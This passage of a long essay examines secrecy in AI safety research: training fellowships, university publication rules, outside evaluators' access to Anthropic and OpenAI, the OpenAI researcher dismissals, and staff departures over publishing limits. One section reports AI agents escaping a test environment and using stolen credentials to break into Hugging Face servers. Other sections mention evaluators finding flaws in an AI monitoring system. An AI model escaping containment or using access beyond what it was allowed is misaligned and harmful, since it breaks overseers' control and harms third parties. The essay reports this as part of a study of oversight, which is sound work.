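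But openness doesn't guarantee that anyone records failures. Kwa's team looked into older AI methods that manipulate symbols, a field with decades of publications. Kwa had the impression that most of those efforts had failed, but he never found out why. MATS has an online database of its fellows' papers, and Kidd says the fellows produced much more than it shows. A nondisclosure norm makes the problem worse because an outsider can't ask the right person what happened.

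The same critic wondered how people were meant to become good enough for MIRI before joining it. A commenter replied that broadly competent people with no experience could easily get funding to learn, which the critic said was big news if true. Since then, training programmes have become one of the main ways into the field.

### How MATS trains people

MATS began as a small pilot in late 2021. By January 2026 it had supported more than 500 researchers, who had co-authored over 160 papers, MATS reports. Fellows in the summer 2026 programme spent 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor from a company, non-profit or government institute. They typically write a research plan and present a poster to people from the field. Roughly three-quarters of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, which requires their mentor's endorsement. In 2026 MATS added an autumn programme, bringing the total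 to three a year.

MATS accepts only about 4–7% of applicants. It advises them to publish blog posts and research findings, both to build a track record and to win strong references. Kidd says that people similarly need a good piece of work with their name on it, enough technical skill, and references from people employers trust to get a job afterwards.

MATS (2026) studied applications to five programmes and found that reviewers' scores for publication record were the most consistent predictor of how well fellows did later. References from AI safety organisations helped applicants more than any other kind. But everything in the applications together explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Published work therefore helps newcomers get noticed, but only roughly predicts how good they will be.

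Most MATS fellows eventually publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracked 148 people from the sixth and seventh programmes, and 113 (76%) had at least one publication. The rate was 86% for those who stayed for the extension and 65% for those who didn't, though MATS chooses the stronger fellows to stay. Only 12 of the 87 people from the ninth programme had published, but they had had about six months to do so, compared with about two years for the sixth. In an earlier MATS survey of alumni, the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post.

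MATS says that about 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, including independent researchers who live on grants. It's hard to say how much publishing contributed to this, because MATS rejects more than 90% of applicants and the people it accepts would probably have done well anyway.

Some MATS alumni found work before they published. When MATS surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025, only 12 of the 33 respondents from the eighth programme had published anything since taking part, yet at least half of respondents across the programmes were working in AI safety. The survey was voluntary, so successful alumni were probably more likely to answer. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

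A secretive institute could provide most of these benefits without publishing anything. Its staff could teach newcomers skills, introduce them to colleagues and write them references. But it would still have to choose whom to teach, and if everyone else were equally secretive, it would have little public work to judge candidates by.

### Public projects at a company with secrets

Anthropic has many commercial secrets, but its training programme avoids most of them. According to Anthropic, fellows mainly use open-source models and the access to commercial models that any customer can buy. They work with a company mentor for four months and aim to produce a public result such as a paper. Applicants don't need a doctorate, experience in machine learning or previous publications.

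Anthropic first planned its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. It reports that more than 200 have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship. An earlier notice put the share who produced papers at over 80%. The newer figure covers more people, some of whom may not have had time to publish, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. Over 35% of fellows from past programmes have joined Anthropic full-time.

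The fellows' work also helps other beginners. One project produced a method for partly tracing the steps a language model takes to reach an answer, and the fellows released it as free software. Anyone can now use it on supported models, change something inside the model, and see whether the answer changes. If Anthropic had kept the method private, only the fellows who built it would have learned from it.

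A company can train newcomers without first trusting them with its secrets if it has useful problems they can work on in public. MIRI would have found this harder in 2018 because it most wanted help with the same research it most wanted to keep secret.

Even Anthropic's approach can't prepare people for every safety job. The people MATS interviewed distinguished researching new safety methods from building those methods into a company's products. An engineer doing the second job might have to make a model less likely to give harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can learn this outside the leading companies, which fill these jobs largely with engineers they already employ.

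## Can universities and outside groups work with researchers who may not share?

Universities and outside groups can work with researchers who keep some results secret, but only if both sides agree beforehand on what the partner may publish. Anthropic's fellows avoid most of the difficulty by working on public projects, but professors and independent evaluators often need to see the information a company or institute most wants to protect.

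### Why academics need to publish

To earn a doctorate, a student has to write a thesis that makes an original contribution to knowledge and defend it before examiners. The university library then normally makes the thesis public. Universities often let students delay this for a year or two, for example to apply for a patent, but rarely let them keep a thesis secret permanently. A student whose results belong to a secretive partner may therefore have nothing to submit.

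A new professor at an American university typically has about six years before the university decides whether to offer tenure, a permanent post. The department asks senior academics elsewhere to judge the candidate's research. If the candidate spent three of those years on unpublished alignment work, these reviewers could read and assess only about half of the candidate's research.

The terms of a partnership can affect whether a student has enough publishable work for a thesis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student needs two publishable projects and plans three with a company, which has a 30% chance of blocking each one. If the company decides each case separately, the student has a 78% chance of being able to publish at least two. If the company guarantees in advance that the student can publish one of the three, the student needs only one of the other two, and the chance rises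 to 91%.

A single guarantee helps much less if the company makes one decision for the whole topic. There is then a 30% chance that the company will block every project it hasn't guaranteed, so the student's chance of success is 70% with or without the guarantee. The student would need two guaranteed projects to be safe.

The possibility that a company will block publication can deter people from starting a project. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed the company's papers, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. He said people hesitated to put time into a project if they didn't expect to get it cleared. A student has more reason to hesitate than an employee, who still has a well-paid job if a paper is blocked.

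### What university rules allow

Stanford University's policy on openness in research bars research programmes that require secrecy, with narrow exceptions. It calls for all interested people to have access "to the underlying data, to the processes, and to the final results of research". A sponsor may read a manuscript before submission and ask for time to file a patent, but the total delay should be no more than 90 days.

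MIT has a similar general policy for its campus, where it does not take on classified research or research that needs a sponsor's permission to publish. It does secret defence work at Lincoln Laboratory instead, a separate site in Lexington, Massachusetts, with its own professional staff.

American export rules also give universities a legal reason for such policies. The rules exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish, so foreign students can usually take part without a licence. A university that lets a sponsor block publication can lose that exemption, which would be a serious problem for a computer science department with many students from abroad.

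These policies mainly restrict what a university may promise a sponsor. They don't force professors to publish results they consider dangerous. Researchers can therefore follow a nondisclosure norm voluntarily even where their university could not agree to a contract with the same effect. An institute with MIRI's 2018 policy could not pay a Stanford group on condition that the group's results stayed internal by default. A company also could not apply DeepMind's six-month embargo to a joint paper with Stanford, because that is about twice as long as Stanford allows.

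Even a 90-day publication delay is long in AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. A limit on delays that suits a patent application in chemistry could still let someone else publish an AI researcher's result first.

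Universities may also find it hard to insist on good terms. David Krueger, by then a professor in Montreal, said many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. A professor who depends on a company for access to those models has little power to reject its conditions.

### Delays happen at universities with open policies

University scientists withhold results too, even where the official policy is openness. For *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997), David Blumenthal and colleagues mailed a survey to 3,394 life scientists at the 50 American universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health, and 2,167 (64%) replied.

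About 20% of respondents said publication of their results had been delayed by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. About 9% had refused to share results with other university scientists in the same period. Among those who reported delays, who could give more than one reason, 46% cited a patent application and 28% said they had wanted to slow the spread of undesired results.

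Scientists who were turning their research into products had about three times the odds of reporting a delay. Those with industry funding also reported more delays, but by a smaller margin. The survey can't show that companies caused the delays, because scientists with commercially valuable results may attract companies. People may also have been reluctant to admit to withholding, which would make the true figures higher.

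This evidence is indirect because it comes from another field and from the early years of commercial biotechnology. It suggests that academic careers can survive an occasional publication delay of more than six months, since a fifth of these scientists had been through one. But most of them worked in established laboratories that were publishing other papers, and hardly any would have withheld all their work.

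### What machine-learning researchers thought in 2019

AI researchers were more open to limits on publication than the field's habits suggest. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. They ran it in September and October 2019, and 524 researchers (17%) completed at least part of it.

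Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise prepublication review, including 20% who agreed strongly. The survey defined this as a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing a piece of work. That is much easier to agree to than letting an employer block a paper. People who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to support review.

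Most respondents (84%) thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and people in industry. Most people in both groups would therefore have accepted a joint project that published its methods but kept its model private.

The survey is dated. Researchers answered it soon after OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse, and years before the commercial race that followed ChatGPT. It also sampled only people who had published at the two conferences, so it left out anyone whose employer kept all their work internal.

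### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, though unlike university researchers they don't need tenure. The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers around the start of October 2026 suggests how easily that cooperation can end.

In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Associated Press (2026). OpenAI let METR investigate and made Tomek Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, to help read the records.

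People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much the investigators should see. Hindustan Times reports that Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak warned that METR would get too little access. METR published its findings in late August.

Meanwhile, Mikita Balesni was trying to persuade AI companies not to build models whose written reasoning humans can't follow. Greenblatt was the outside researcher OpenAI had allowed him to discuss the idea with. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

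OpenAI's security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages when chatting with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI fired all three. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

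Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He told the Wall Street Journal that the company had objected to his use of "unsanctioned channels". Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

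Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. In her account, published by Financial Express, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove that access when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the complaint was.

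OpenAI says all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR they did so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns and says it forgives mistakes made in good faith.

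OpenAI has not said publicly which information it believes the three mishandled. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal for an employer, but without those details outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers have an interest in having their own version believed, and METR declined to comment to NPR.

The three fired employees say the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues. In their open letter, they write that staff no longer know what they are allowed to do, especially when working with outside experts. OpenAI replies that many of its researchers work productively with outside groups. The evidence of fear is second-hand, since it comes from the fired employees, and no current employee has described it under their own name.

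Even if OpenAI is entirely right, it would be reasonable for colleagues to be somewhat cautious. If they don't know which message or conversation broke the rules, they can only protect themselves by writing and talking less. Staff at groups like METR would then hear less from the people who understand the systems best.

The rules may have been clear but incomplete. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing its procedures during the Hugging Face investigation. A clear general ban on disclosing secrets can still leave an employee unsure whether to answer an auditor's question on a particular app. Korbak now wants companies to write specific rules for how staff deal with auditors.

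### What Anthropic and OpenAI let METR see

METR's terms with Anthropic and OpenAI became public in October 2026. Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks quoted in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The OpenAI terms below come from The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

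| | Anthropic, announced 15 October | OpenAI pilot, published 22 October |
|---|---|---|
| Outside staff | Six from METR | One from METR and one from Redwood |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort and on devices that stayed on site |
| Publication | No company veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Only a broad summary of a 61-page internal report |
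| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR may question them in public | OpenAI may remove sensitive information, and the evaluators may not reveal on their own that it did |

Anthropic's terms are clearly better for METR, but the two arrangements had different purposes. The OpenAI pilot was a three-week test of one monitoring system. It ended on 11 August, a month before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access. The pilot was still useful because the evaluators found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

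Anthropic does not let METR see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the internal design of its models). It considers architecture especially likely to leak, and this is also the kind of information Balesni and Korbak were worried about. So METR can have a desk, a laptop and access to internal systems at Anthropic without seeing information that matters a great deal to safety.

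Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company withholds some safety information because it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who sees only a blank space in a report may not be able to tell readers which reason applied.

METR's terms are also unusually generous for an outside group. Anthropic is planning three levels of access, with METR at the top. Groups at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is starting there. A university group with no history of working with Anthropic could probably expect similar terms, and MIT's rule against needing a sponsor's permission to publish might prevent a group there from accepting them.

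### What outsiders could publish in November

On 5 November METR released a review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The investigation took 11 weeks, so it began well before Anthropic announced the new terms. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and saw no significant bottleneck to further progress.

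METR noted that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. The commentator thezvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can see METR's conclusion on that question but can't check the reasoning. Many will accept it because they trust METR. A little-known academic who published a conclusion with the evidence removed would probably get less credit for it.

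On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo's terms are more open than those of the summer pilot. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

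Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This protects the company's secrets and gives readers some warning of what is missing. It may also reassure employees, because the company decides what Apollo can repeat from an interview.

The other agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Transluce, another assessor, can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's promise, because the assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages and can talk only to some of the staff. The three dismissed researchers also objected. Balesni recalled asking colleagues in his last week at OpenAI why the company was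 still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more.

### Secrecy spreads to the partner

An outside group that accepts a company's secrets has to keep them from some of its own staff. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers directly involved know about the most sensitive work on unreleased models, and they refer to it by codename. A METR employee on such a project may be unable to tell a future employer, or colleagues outside the project, which company it concerns.

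Protecting sensitive information takes money as well as discipline. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It also reported two security incidents that year, and believes neither exposed sensitive information. Few university groups could pay for comparable protection. Their students also come and go, and give talks about their work.

A group that depends on a company's goodwill may criticise it less. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on a pilot with several companies, METR said it had tried not to invite comparisons between them. It also called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. One reader replied that METR needed the relationship more than the companies did, since they could leave the process at any time.

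### Terms that make joint work possible

A partnership needs written rules on sharing before anyone exchanges information. The rules should state who may talk to each other, which topics they may discuss, which apps they may use, and who can quickly answer questions about doubtful cases. Any accusation of a breach should also be in writing. Rules like these could have settled whether Korbak was allowed to use Signal, though they would not have prevented every dispute at OpenAI and are unrelated to Wang's email.

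The rules have to give outsiders enough access to do their work. According to The Decoder, METR has said that properly investigating an AI system's misbehaviour requires running the models involved, reading complete records and interviewing staff. In October, METR asked companies to allow private interviews. If a manager sits in on every conversation, employees who are afraid of disclosing something they shouldn't will say very little.

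The partners should also set a time limit for reviewing drafts. A company might get 30 days to mark specific passages for removal, and the authors could publish if it didn't reply. Any extension should end within 90 days of the first submission, to stay within Stanford's limit. Having a deadline matters more than the exact number of days, because an open-ended review can block publication indefinitely without anyone having to justify it.

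The third requirement is a part of the project that the outside partner can publish whatever else happens. For an evaluator, this could be a description of the methods, the main conclusions and a note of where the company removed something. For a student, it should be a complete piece of research, such as an experiment on a model that anyone can download, because a thesis has to include the evidence for its conclusions.

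A commercial partner can usually agree to this, because it knows which of its secrets are valuable. This is harder for a group that withholds results out of concern about risk, because it can't promise to publish a result before it knows what the result is. Soares thought MIRI might need years to find out whether a piece of its research was dangerous. Such a group could guarantee publication of work on a safer, better-understood question and keep the rest of the project separate. If it has no such question, it would do better to work with a tenured professor, who can go a few years without publishing, than with a doctoral student.

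## Does secrecy damage morale and drive people out?

Secrecy has worn some researchers down and helped drive others out, but nearly everyone who gave it as a reason for leaving had other reasons too. Many of them objected less to the secrecy itself than to the purpose they thought it served. Most of the detailed accounts come from MIRI, and the evidence from company laboratories is indirect.

### How silence could wear people down

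Researchers who can't publish get recognition only from the few people who have read their work. Clifford Cocks did well with recognition only from inside GCHQ, but GCHQ was a large agency. In a team of four, a good result can impress at most three colleagues, who may be too busy to follow it closely.

Criticism from outsiders is often unpleasant, but researchers also learn from it whether they are making progress. Without it, someone with doubts about a project can ask only colleagues already committed to it. Demski, who felt somewhat burned out after his secret work at MIRI, missed this kind of feedback.

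Some institutes also keep projects secret from their own staff, so people can't tell whether a colleague is repeating their work or has already solved the problem they are stuck on.

Secrecy can also stop researchers from explaining what they work on or why they left a job. Someone who resigned over a confidential disagreement has to give a vague answer at the next job interview, and the interviewer may suspect they were fired. The colleagues who stayed may not know why they left either.

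Secrecy can make researchers want to leave but also keep them from leaving, because those with no recent public work will find it harder to get another job. Low staff turnover at a secretive institute is therefore weak evidence of good morale. Some people may like secrecy, though. MIRI's researchers reported that they thought more freely in private, and people who dislike writing papers don't have to write them.

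### Taylor's account of MIRI

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so she left before it announced its nondisclosure policy. She had turned down a better-paid research job at Google because she thought alignment was more important. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor describes her research at MIRI as fun, at least for a time, and says it included some of her best work, such as logical induction, which MIRI published.

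Around 2017 MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, and by Taylor's account the institute became very secretive. Many of her colleagues worked on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

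That arrangement could still prevent some duplicated work, but it depended heavily on the executive. A team of ten has 45 pairs of colleagues who might be able to help each other. If they can't ask each other, the executive has to notice every useful match, working from descriptions of research that the researchers understand better.

Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when people would develop advanced AI. People discouraged her, arguing that a real conversation about the subject would make AI arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous the forecasts were.

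She disagreed with her colleagues about how soon AI would arrive and how much secrecy it called for. She says they worked hard to persuade her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. She also didn't feel free to discuss the limits on what she could say, which made them hard to criticise. MIRI did not pressure her to sign a non-disclosure agreement when she left, but she waited about four years to write at length about her time there, largely because she was afraid.

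Taylor, who also had health problems in this period, wrote that she wasn't sad to have gone to MIRI and had no reason to think that Google or a university would have been better for her career. Her account is evidence that secrecy can make a job unpleasant, but not that it ruined her prospects.

### What her colleagues replied

Soares replied to Taylor in the comments on a follow-up post she published as jessicata. He found many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and said he had felt a barrier to communication between them since the end of her time at MIRI. He thought she had misread his perspective and felt pressure to adopt it, and that she might well agree he had not coerced her on purpose. He replied only to passages that cited him personally, and wasn't sure he had identified all the conversations she meant.

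Duncan Sabien, who by then worked for MIRI in a non-technical job, was harsher. He had not been there at the same time as Taylor, and he objected to how she presented her evidence. He thought her confident summaries hid how much she had interpreted the facts that anyone could have observed.

Taylor accepted some of this. She corrected a factual mistake, agreed that nobody's memory is perfect and said she could have asked more questions at the time, although she had felt there were downsides to asking. She clearly remembered hearing about one disputed policy at a meeting, but acknowledged that some others did not. She also said wanting to protect a friend from blame had probably made her write more like a lawyer.

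These objections cast more doubt on Taylor's descriptions of what other people meant than on her reports of specific instructions, such as the one about not asking colleagues. But people who agree that a conversation took place can still remember it differently, and a spoken rule leaves no document to check.

Some of the disagreement was about whether MIRI had got worse. Taylor said that it had produced far fewer good publications since 2017 and that she didn't believe its private research was as good as its earlier public work. She admitted that disillusionment might have made her exaggerate the change. Another commenter shared her sense that something important had been lost around then. Outsiders couldn't read the private research to check, and MIRI couldn't use it to rebut the criticism without releasing it.

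Soares and Taylor also both found it awkward to argue in public. Soares disliked the idea of an employer criticising everything a former employee had said, and asked Taylor's permission first. A member of Taylor's family had worried that her post would burn bridges. Many former employees would probably decide that such a post wasn't worth the trouble, so other accounts, good and bad, may have gone unwritten.

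### Careers and departures at DeepMind

Company researchers have complained more openly, usually about a review process that got stricter after they joined. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025, left because getting papers approved had become much harder. He wrote that he had kept publishing only by forcing papers through regardless of the rules, which outsiders might not have realized. He blamed DeepMind's leaders and praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

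A month later the Financial Times reported on DeepMind's tighter review and six-month embargo. It had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers completely, including ones that compared its Gemini models unfavourably with competitors'. DeepMind also stopped some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile.

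One of the scientists told the newspaper that being unable to publish kills a researcher's career. Some scientists left as a direct result of the restrictions. DeepMind acknowledged that it had changed its policy.

The complaints were partly about DeepMind's shift toward products. A former DeepMind researcher quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* said the company had come to care more about products and less about releasing results for the public good. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and were suddenly asked to build products for Google. These people might have been almost as unhappy working on Gemini even if DeepMind had let them publish everything.

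Zeki's figures don't show how many people secrecy drove out. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. That ratio can fall without any increase in departures. If a laboratory loses 100 people every year and cuts its annual hiring from 1,200 to 200, the number of hires per departure falls from 12 to 2.

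Anthropic had the best ratio of the leading laboratories in 2025, at 22 to 1, and OpenAI's was 5.7 to 1. Both keep many secrets, so secrecy alone can't explain DeepMind's trouble. Both also started small and grew very fast, which raises the ratio.

DeepMind had other problems at the time. Fortune (2026) reports that delayed models, the loss of well-known colleagues and a public fight over defence contracts had left staff wondering whether Google had lost its way.

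### Meta and OpenAI

In 2025, Meta also began requiring a stricter internal review before projects at FAIR, its research division, could be released. Some employees said this limited their scientific freedom. The Information reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that LeCun considered stepping down that September, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*.

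LeCun, Meta's most famous AI researcher, had at least one other reason to leave. Meta had made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratories, and LeCun openly rejected the approach behind large language models, on which Meta was spending heavily. He left around the end of the year to start his own company, which would have made sense for someone with his views even if the review had not changed.

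Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and then advised the company on its readiness for advanced AI, helped write several versions of its publication policy before he found it too restrictive. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024), he called some limits on publishing in industry reasonable, but said that for him they had "become too much". He explained that OpenAI was so prominent, and so many people reviewed its work from different angles, that he couldn't publish on all the topics he cared about.

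Brundage also wanted more independence and felt he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. He couldn't say which reason mattered most. His case is still informative because he was a senior employee who accepted review in principle but left partly because there was so much of it.

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, made a more serious accusation when he left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* summarises a Wired report that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on how AI could harm the economy. Four sources said at least two members of the economic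 research team had left over this.

Soon afterwards Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that he didn't want the company to avoid hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI had brought AI into the world, people expected it to take responsibility for the results, so it should build solutions as well as publish research about problems.

A company could follow Kwon's principle and still publish all its bad news. But economists who measure job losses usually can't build the solution, so they may wait a long time if publication depends on having one. Cunningham's complaint is also weak evidence of how people feel about withholding dangerous results, because no one suggested that his team's findings would help anyone build a more powerful AI system.

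### Contracts that continue after the job

From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the ban existed. People who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreements became public only after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, shared details with Vox reporter Kelsey Piper.

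Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then removed the ban from its standard exit papers and told most former employees it would no longer hold them to it.

Keeping the ban on criticism secret probably did more damage than the ban itself. People who know that a former employee is barred from criticising OpenAI won't read much into that person's silence, but people who don't know may take it as a sign that the person left happy. Every quiet departure could therefore have given job candidates and colleagues too good an impression of the company.

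The dispute over DeepMind's lifetime non-disparagement clause began on 21 October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, defied the clause in her contract by telling the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. Andreas Kirsch, who had left earlier that month over the same issue, posted the clause's wording the same day. He said he had formally complained about the clause in September and nothing had changed.

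The interview prompted other British staff to look at their contracts. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji that read "1984", according to IBTimes UK. Within two weeks of the interview, Google had promised not to enforce the clause against departing staff and announced softer terms for new hires. It also said it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", NDTV reports.

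Staff who found the clause only that autumn can't have kept quiet because of it before then. Liguori described a more general fear, telling the BBC that people felt watched and were scared of retaliation and of putting their careers at risk. Google answered that it had dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 describe similar fear among their former colleagues.

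Once employees know about a clause, it can deter them from speaking even if no court would enforce it. One DeepMind employee suspected that the purpose was to intimidate. Anyone who wants to speak must weigh a small chance of an expensive lawsuit against a benefit that goes mostly to other people. Google's promise not to sue reduces that risk, but changing existing contracts would give employees more certainty.

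Many people who leave do speak publicly, though. A February article by CNN (2026) described a wave of AI researchers and executives who were resigning and issuing public warnings. One of them, the former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned that "the world is in peril". Such warnings usually don't depend on confidential facts. A researcher whose objection concerns an unpublished result has a harder time, because readers may not understand the objection without the result.

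### Would people accept silence for a good reason?

Most of these disputes mix anger at secrecy with anger at what it protects. Liguori and Kirsch left because of military work, and so did Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who gave his reasons in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Letting them criticise Google freely would not have removed their main objection. Cunningham, by contrast, objected that restrictions distorted his team's findings in the company's favour.

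Carlini believes that research on security flaws should be open by default, because no organisation can make enough progress alone. But he accepted that Anthropic kept its work on products and on training better models secret. As far as he could tell, it published its safety research because it saw safety as something everyone needed. He spent more than twenty hours talking to people there before deciding to join, and admitted that he might have received assurances that others wouldn't get.

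This suggests that people care about the reason for secrecy, but Carlini gave up very little, because the principle he accepts allows him to publish his own research. A stronger test would be someone who agrees that their best result is dangerous, withholds it for years and remains content.

MIRI's researchers were closer to that position, and their reactions varied. Taylor found the secrecy oppressive and rejected much of the reasoning behind it. Jeremy Gillen thought the rules on Soares's later project were basically reasonable and valued his time there. Demski's main complaint was that he couldn't see how secret research would ever do any good. A researcher can agree that a result is too dangerous to publish and still lose heart if there is no plan for using it.

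People may also accept silence without agreeing with it, because they want the job. One researcher leaving METR for OpenAI posted a collection of opinions the day before starting, partly because they might be hard to express later. In the same post, the researcher called the new job super exciting.

Asking current staff whether they agree with their employer's secrecy policy would not be enough to show that agreement makes silence easier. Those who disagreed most may never have applied or may already have left. Others may have talked themselves into agreeing because they had to follow the rules anyway. People who leave angry may likewise decide afterwards that the reasons for the policy were never good.

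A survey experiment would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could all consider the same job, with the same salary and ban on publishing, but each would see one of three reasons for the ban, chosen at random: the employer fears misuse, wants to stay ahead of rivals, or wants to avoid embarrassment. If people wanted less extra pay to accept the ban when the reason was misuse, the explanation would have caused the difference. But they would be responding to an imaginary employer whose motives they had no cause to doubt, whereas OpenAI's staff have seen both safety and commercial reasons for withholding the same facts.

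New secrecy rules that employers impose on existing staff offer more realistic evidence, because those staff didn't choose the job with the rules in mind. DeepMind's embargo covered some generative AI papers, so its effect should be largest among people who work on language models. Zeki found that specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, but only 15.6% of those who joined. This is consistent with the embargo driving people out, but these are also the people rivals most want to hire, which could also explain the difference.

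To learn whether the reason for secrecy also matters, someone would have to compare teams that withhold work because it is dangerous with teams that withhold it because it is valuable. Ideally, they would ask new hires what they think of the policy, then record who leaves and why.

A single alignment institute is too small for this study. An institute might have 20 researchers, ten who agree with the policy and ten who don't, and within three years lose four who disagree and two who agree. If agreement made no difference and six of the 20 left at random, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur about 31% of the time. The study would need to combine records from several organisations, which would have to release former staff from any clause that stopped them from answering honestly.

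## What can take the place of publication?

An institute that withholds results can still protect its researchers' claims to have found them first, find people to critique their work, and give them something to show future employers. But it needs a separate arrangement for each of these, and the wider field can't read or build on a result while it stays secret.

### Papers held back at the journal

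Just before the Second World War, physicists tried to separate priority, the credit for making a discovery first, from publication. In early 1939 they had just learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction would follow. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would use published research on uranium to make a bomb.

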